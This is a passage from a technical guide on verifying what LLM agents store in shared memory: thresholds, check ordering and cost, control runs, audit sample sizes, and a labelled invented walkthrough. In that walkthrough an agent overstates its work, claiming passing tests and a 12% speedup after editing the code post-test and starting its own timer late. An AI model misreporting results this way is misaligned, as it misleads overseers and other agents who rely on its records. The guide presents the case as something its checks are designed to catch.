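| Twenty agents read it | 100 | 40 | 2.5% | 99% |
| Twenty agents, but withdrawal prevents nine tenths of the harm | 10 | 40 | 2.5% | 90% |
| Twenty agents, and later actions can't be undone | 1,000 | 40 | 2.5% | 99.9% |

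More readers increase the harm from a false record, but also the value of a correct one. They are a reason to check more candidates thoroughly, rather than simply to reject more. Withdrawal and irreversible actions mainly affect $H$, so they move the threshold for admission. (The formula assumes that $w$ is an accurate probability and that the strong check never makes a mistake.)

The study of shared memory by Li and colleagues gives another reason to avoid losing true records. A model that could answer only from the memory repeated an uncontested false belief in 97% to 99% of tests. When the memory also held one true belief, the model gave only the false value in 24 of 160 tests and both values in another 46. The true belief helped less when the memory held three or more false ones. A gate that rejects a correction can therefore make an existing false record more harmful. Li and colleagues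 could measure the effect of a competing true belief in only one type of scenario, where agents received conflicting evidence and a confirmation arrived later.

A team should test withdrawal before relying on it to justify a looser gate. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proves that its rollback method keeps every belief whose support doesn't depend on the withdrawn one, so removing a bad record need not remove good ones. But withdrawal reaches a dependent record only if the link to it was recorded. *MemTX* also labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, which doesn't fit a refund that a team can cancel only before it settles.

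### The order of the checks

If a candidate must pass every check, the harness should run the checks in sequence and stop at the first rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that stopping early reduces the number of checks the harness runs without changing which candidates pass.

Suppose that 100 candidates arrive and that each check rejects a fixed share of whatever reaches it. The prices and rates are invented.

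| Check | Cost per candidate | Share rejected | Cost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log and file hashes | \$0.01 | 20% | \$0.05 |
| Model review | \$0.10 | 25% | \$0.40 |
| Clean rerun | \$2.00 | 10% | \$20.00 |

In this order, the harness spends \$1 on 100 log checks, \$8 on 80 reviews and \$120 on 60 reruns, a total of \$129. The reverse order costs about \$210. Either order admits 54 candidates. The best order follows the last column rather than price alone, because a cheap check that rejects almost nothing shouldn't come first.

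The clean rerun accounts for most of the cost, as it often will in practice. On PreAct's phone tasks, for example, verification took longer than the original solve. If the six rejected candidates are all false, the team pays \$20 for each false record it keeps out. If only one of the 60 were false, catching it would cost \$120. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for a chain of agents. A more expensive check is worth using when its extra cost is less than the expected loss from the corrupted inputs that only it would catch, so another check is harder to justify when the earlier ones are good.

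A more expensive check isn't always better. *Sherlock* (2025) compared verifiers on several tasks and found that the one offering the best value for money varied even among tasks of the same kind, and that extra verification sometimes reduced accuracy. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of the agent's work cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as running a coding agent without a verifier. Checking every step may still help the agent finish the task, but a team that only wants to keep false claims out of memory can save money by checking only finished candidates.

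### Controls for a fair test

A fair test of whether a gate selects the right records requires running several versions of the agent on the same tasks. If scores rise after a team installs a gate, the cause may be a shorter memory or easier later tasks rather than better selection.

| Version for comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No memory | Does the memory help at all? |
| Store everything | Does the gate improve on having none? |
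| Random deletion to the same size | Does it matter which records the gate removes? |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Would any extra text have helped as much? |

The last version comes from *agent-memory-bench*, a project that matches the text to a real set of notes in number of lines and words. This is a sensible precaution because Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless lessons sometimes worked nearly as well as real ones. The project also counts a task as damaged when the agent with a memory fails it and the agent without one solves it. Those counts need repeated runs, because if both agents solve a task 80% of the time, 16% of paired runs will show damage by chance.

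Random deletion is a valid control only if it leaves a memory the same size as the gate does. Zhang and Li compared their gate with random admission and concluded that its benefit on contaminated data came from judging correctness. But their figures for the LoCoMo conversations imply that random admission kept about 86% of the test statements and the gate only 44%. Zhu and colleagues used a better control, matching the number of accepted lessons within each task. However, they compared only the quality of the lessons, so we don't know how agents would perform with a randomly reduced memory of the same size.

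Each version needs runs with several seeds, rebuilding the memory each time, because a few early records can determine what it later contains. The test tasks should be different from those used to build the memory. To test on new tasks, Zhu and colleagues built the memory on one half of the tasks and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and started again with an empty memory. They repeated the whole procedure three times. Swapping uses every task for testing without letting an agent see a lesson drawn from that same task.

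The harness should also log which records the agents received. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored the right rule for recurring puzzles but retrieved it on only 40 of 154 occasions. A test in that framework would be a poor measure of the gate's effect, because agents rarely saw the records the gate had admitted.

Varying the number of retrieved lessons can provide another clue to whether the gate works. In tests with a different model, agents using EDV's memory scored 86.0%, 87.5% and 88.6% with one, two and three lessons, while agents using ReasoningBank scored 82.5%, 81.0% and 79.3%. False lessons could cause ReasoningBank's decline, but so could irrelevant ones, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

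### How many records to audit

These comparisons measure how useful the memory is. Someone has to check a random sample of records to find out how much of the memory is false. Zhang and Li also expect teams to estimate contamination in a deployed memory through audits or human review.

Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen records and finds none false. If 5% of the memory were false, the chance of such a clean sample would be

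$$0.95^{60}\approx0.046,$$

or 4.6%. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the contamination rate is below about 5%. It can't say that the rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of $n$ records puts the rate below about $3/n$, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

If the auditor finds one false record among the 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%. To allow for one false record and still claim a false-record rate below 5%, a team needs to check 93 records. It has to choose the sample size before starting, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would be misleading here too.

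The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a false record. If the auditor misses one in five, the limit after 60 clean results is about 6% instead of 5%. The gate's own model is a worse auditor because it tends to approve the same false records again. The auditor should query the database, rerun the program or read the original source.

An audit of admitted records measures only precision. To estimate $r$ and $f$, the team also needs a random sample of rejected candidates, so it has to store those candidates where agents can't read them. It should audit important topics separately, because a sample of 60 records from the whole memory may include none about payments. If agents read a few records far more often than the rest, the team can sample from the retrieval log to estimate how often agents receive a false record.

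### An invented claim, checked from start to finish

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent has changed a nightly job that merges customer files, and it reports that "tests pass and the job runs 12% faster". It proposes the lesson "Sort the files before merging to save time." Twenty agents will be able to read the record.

| Check | What it finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log, exit code and file hashes | The tests passed, but the agent edited the program afterwards. | Send it back. The tests pass on the final version, so continue. |
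| End state | The old and new versions produce the same merged file, and nothing else has changed. | Continue. |
| Scorer | The agent's own timer started only after the files had loaded. | Discard the 12% and use the harness's timer. |
| Review by two models | The same edit also enlarged the read buffer, so the sort may not be the cause. | Hold the lesson, but keep testing the program. |
| Clean rerun without the agent | The output is right, and the job runs 8% faster. | Continue, but don't store the 8%. |
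| Ten fresh timings of each version, in pairs | The average gain is 6.1%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. After eight attempted changes, the job needs a gain of about 3.7% to pass. | Accept the gain as real. |
| Files not used during development | Large files merge about 6% faster, but small ones show no gain. | Limit the claim to large files. |
| Each change tested alone | The larger buffer accounts for the gain, and sorting adds nothing measurable. | Reject the lesson, remove the sort, and repeat the earlier checks on the new version. |
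| Consequences of an error | The team can withdraw the record and rerun the job from saved files. | Admit the corrected record. |
| New test after a database upgrade six weeks later | The gain has disappeared. | Quarantine the record and any records derived from it. |

The record stored in memory reads: "Enlarging the read buffer made the merge job about 6% faster on large files but no faster on small ones. This was the best of eight changes, and ten paired runs confirmed it. It should be tested again after a database upgrade." The record also links to the logs, the timings and the exact version of the program.
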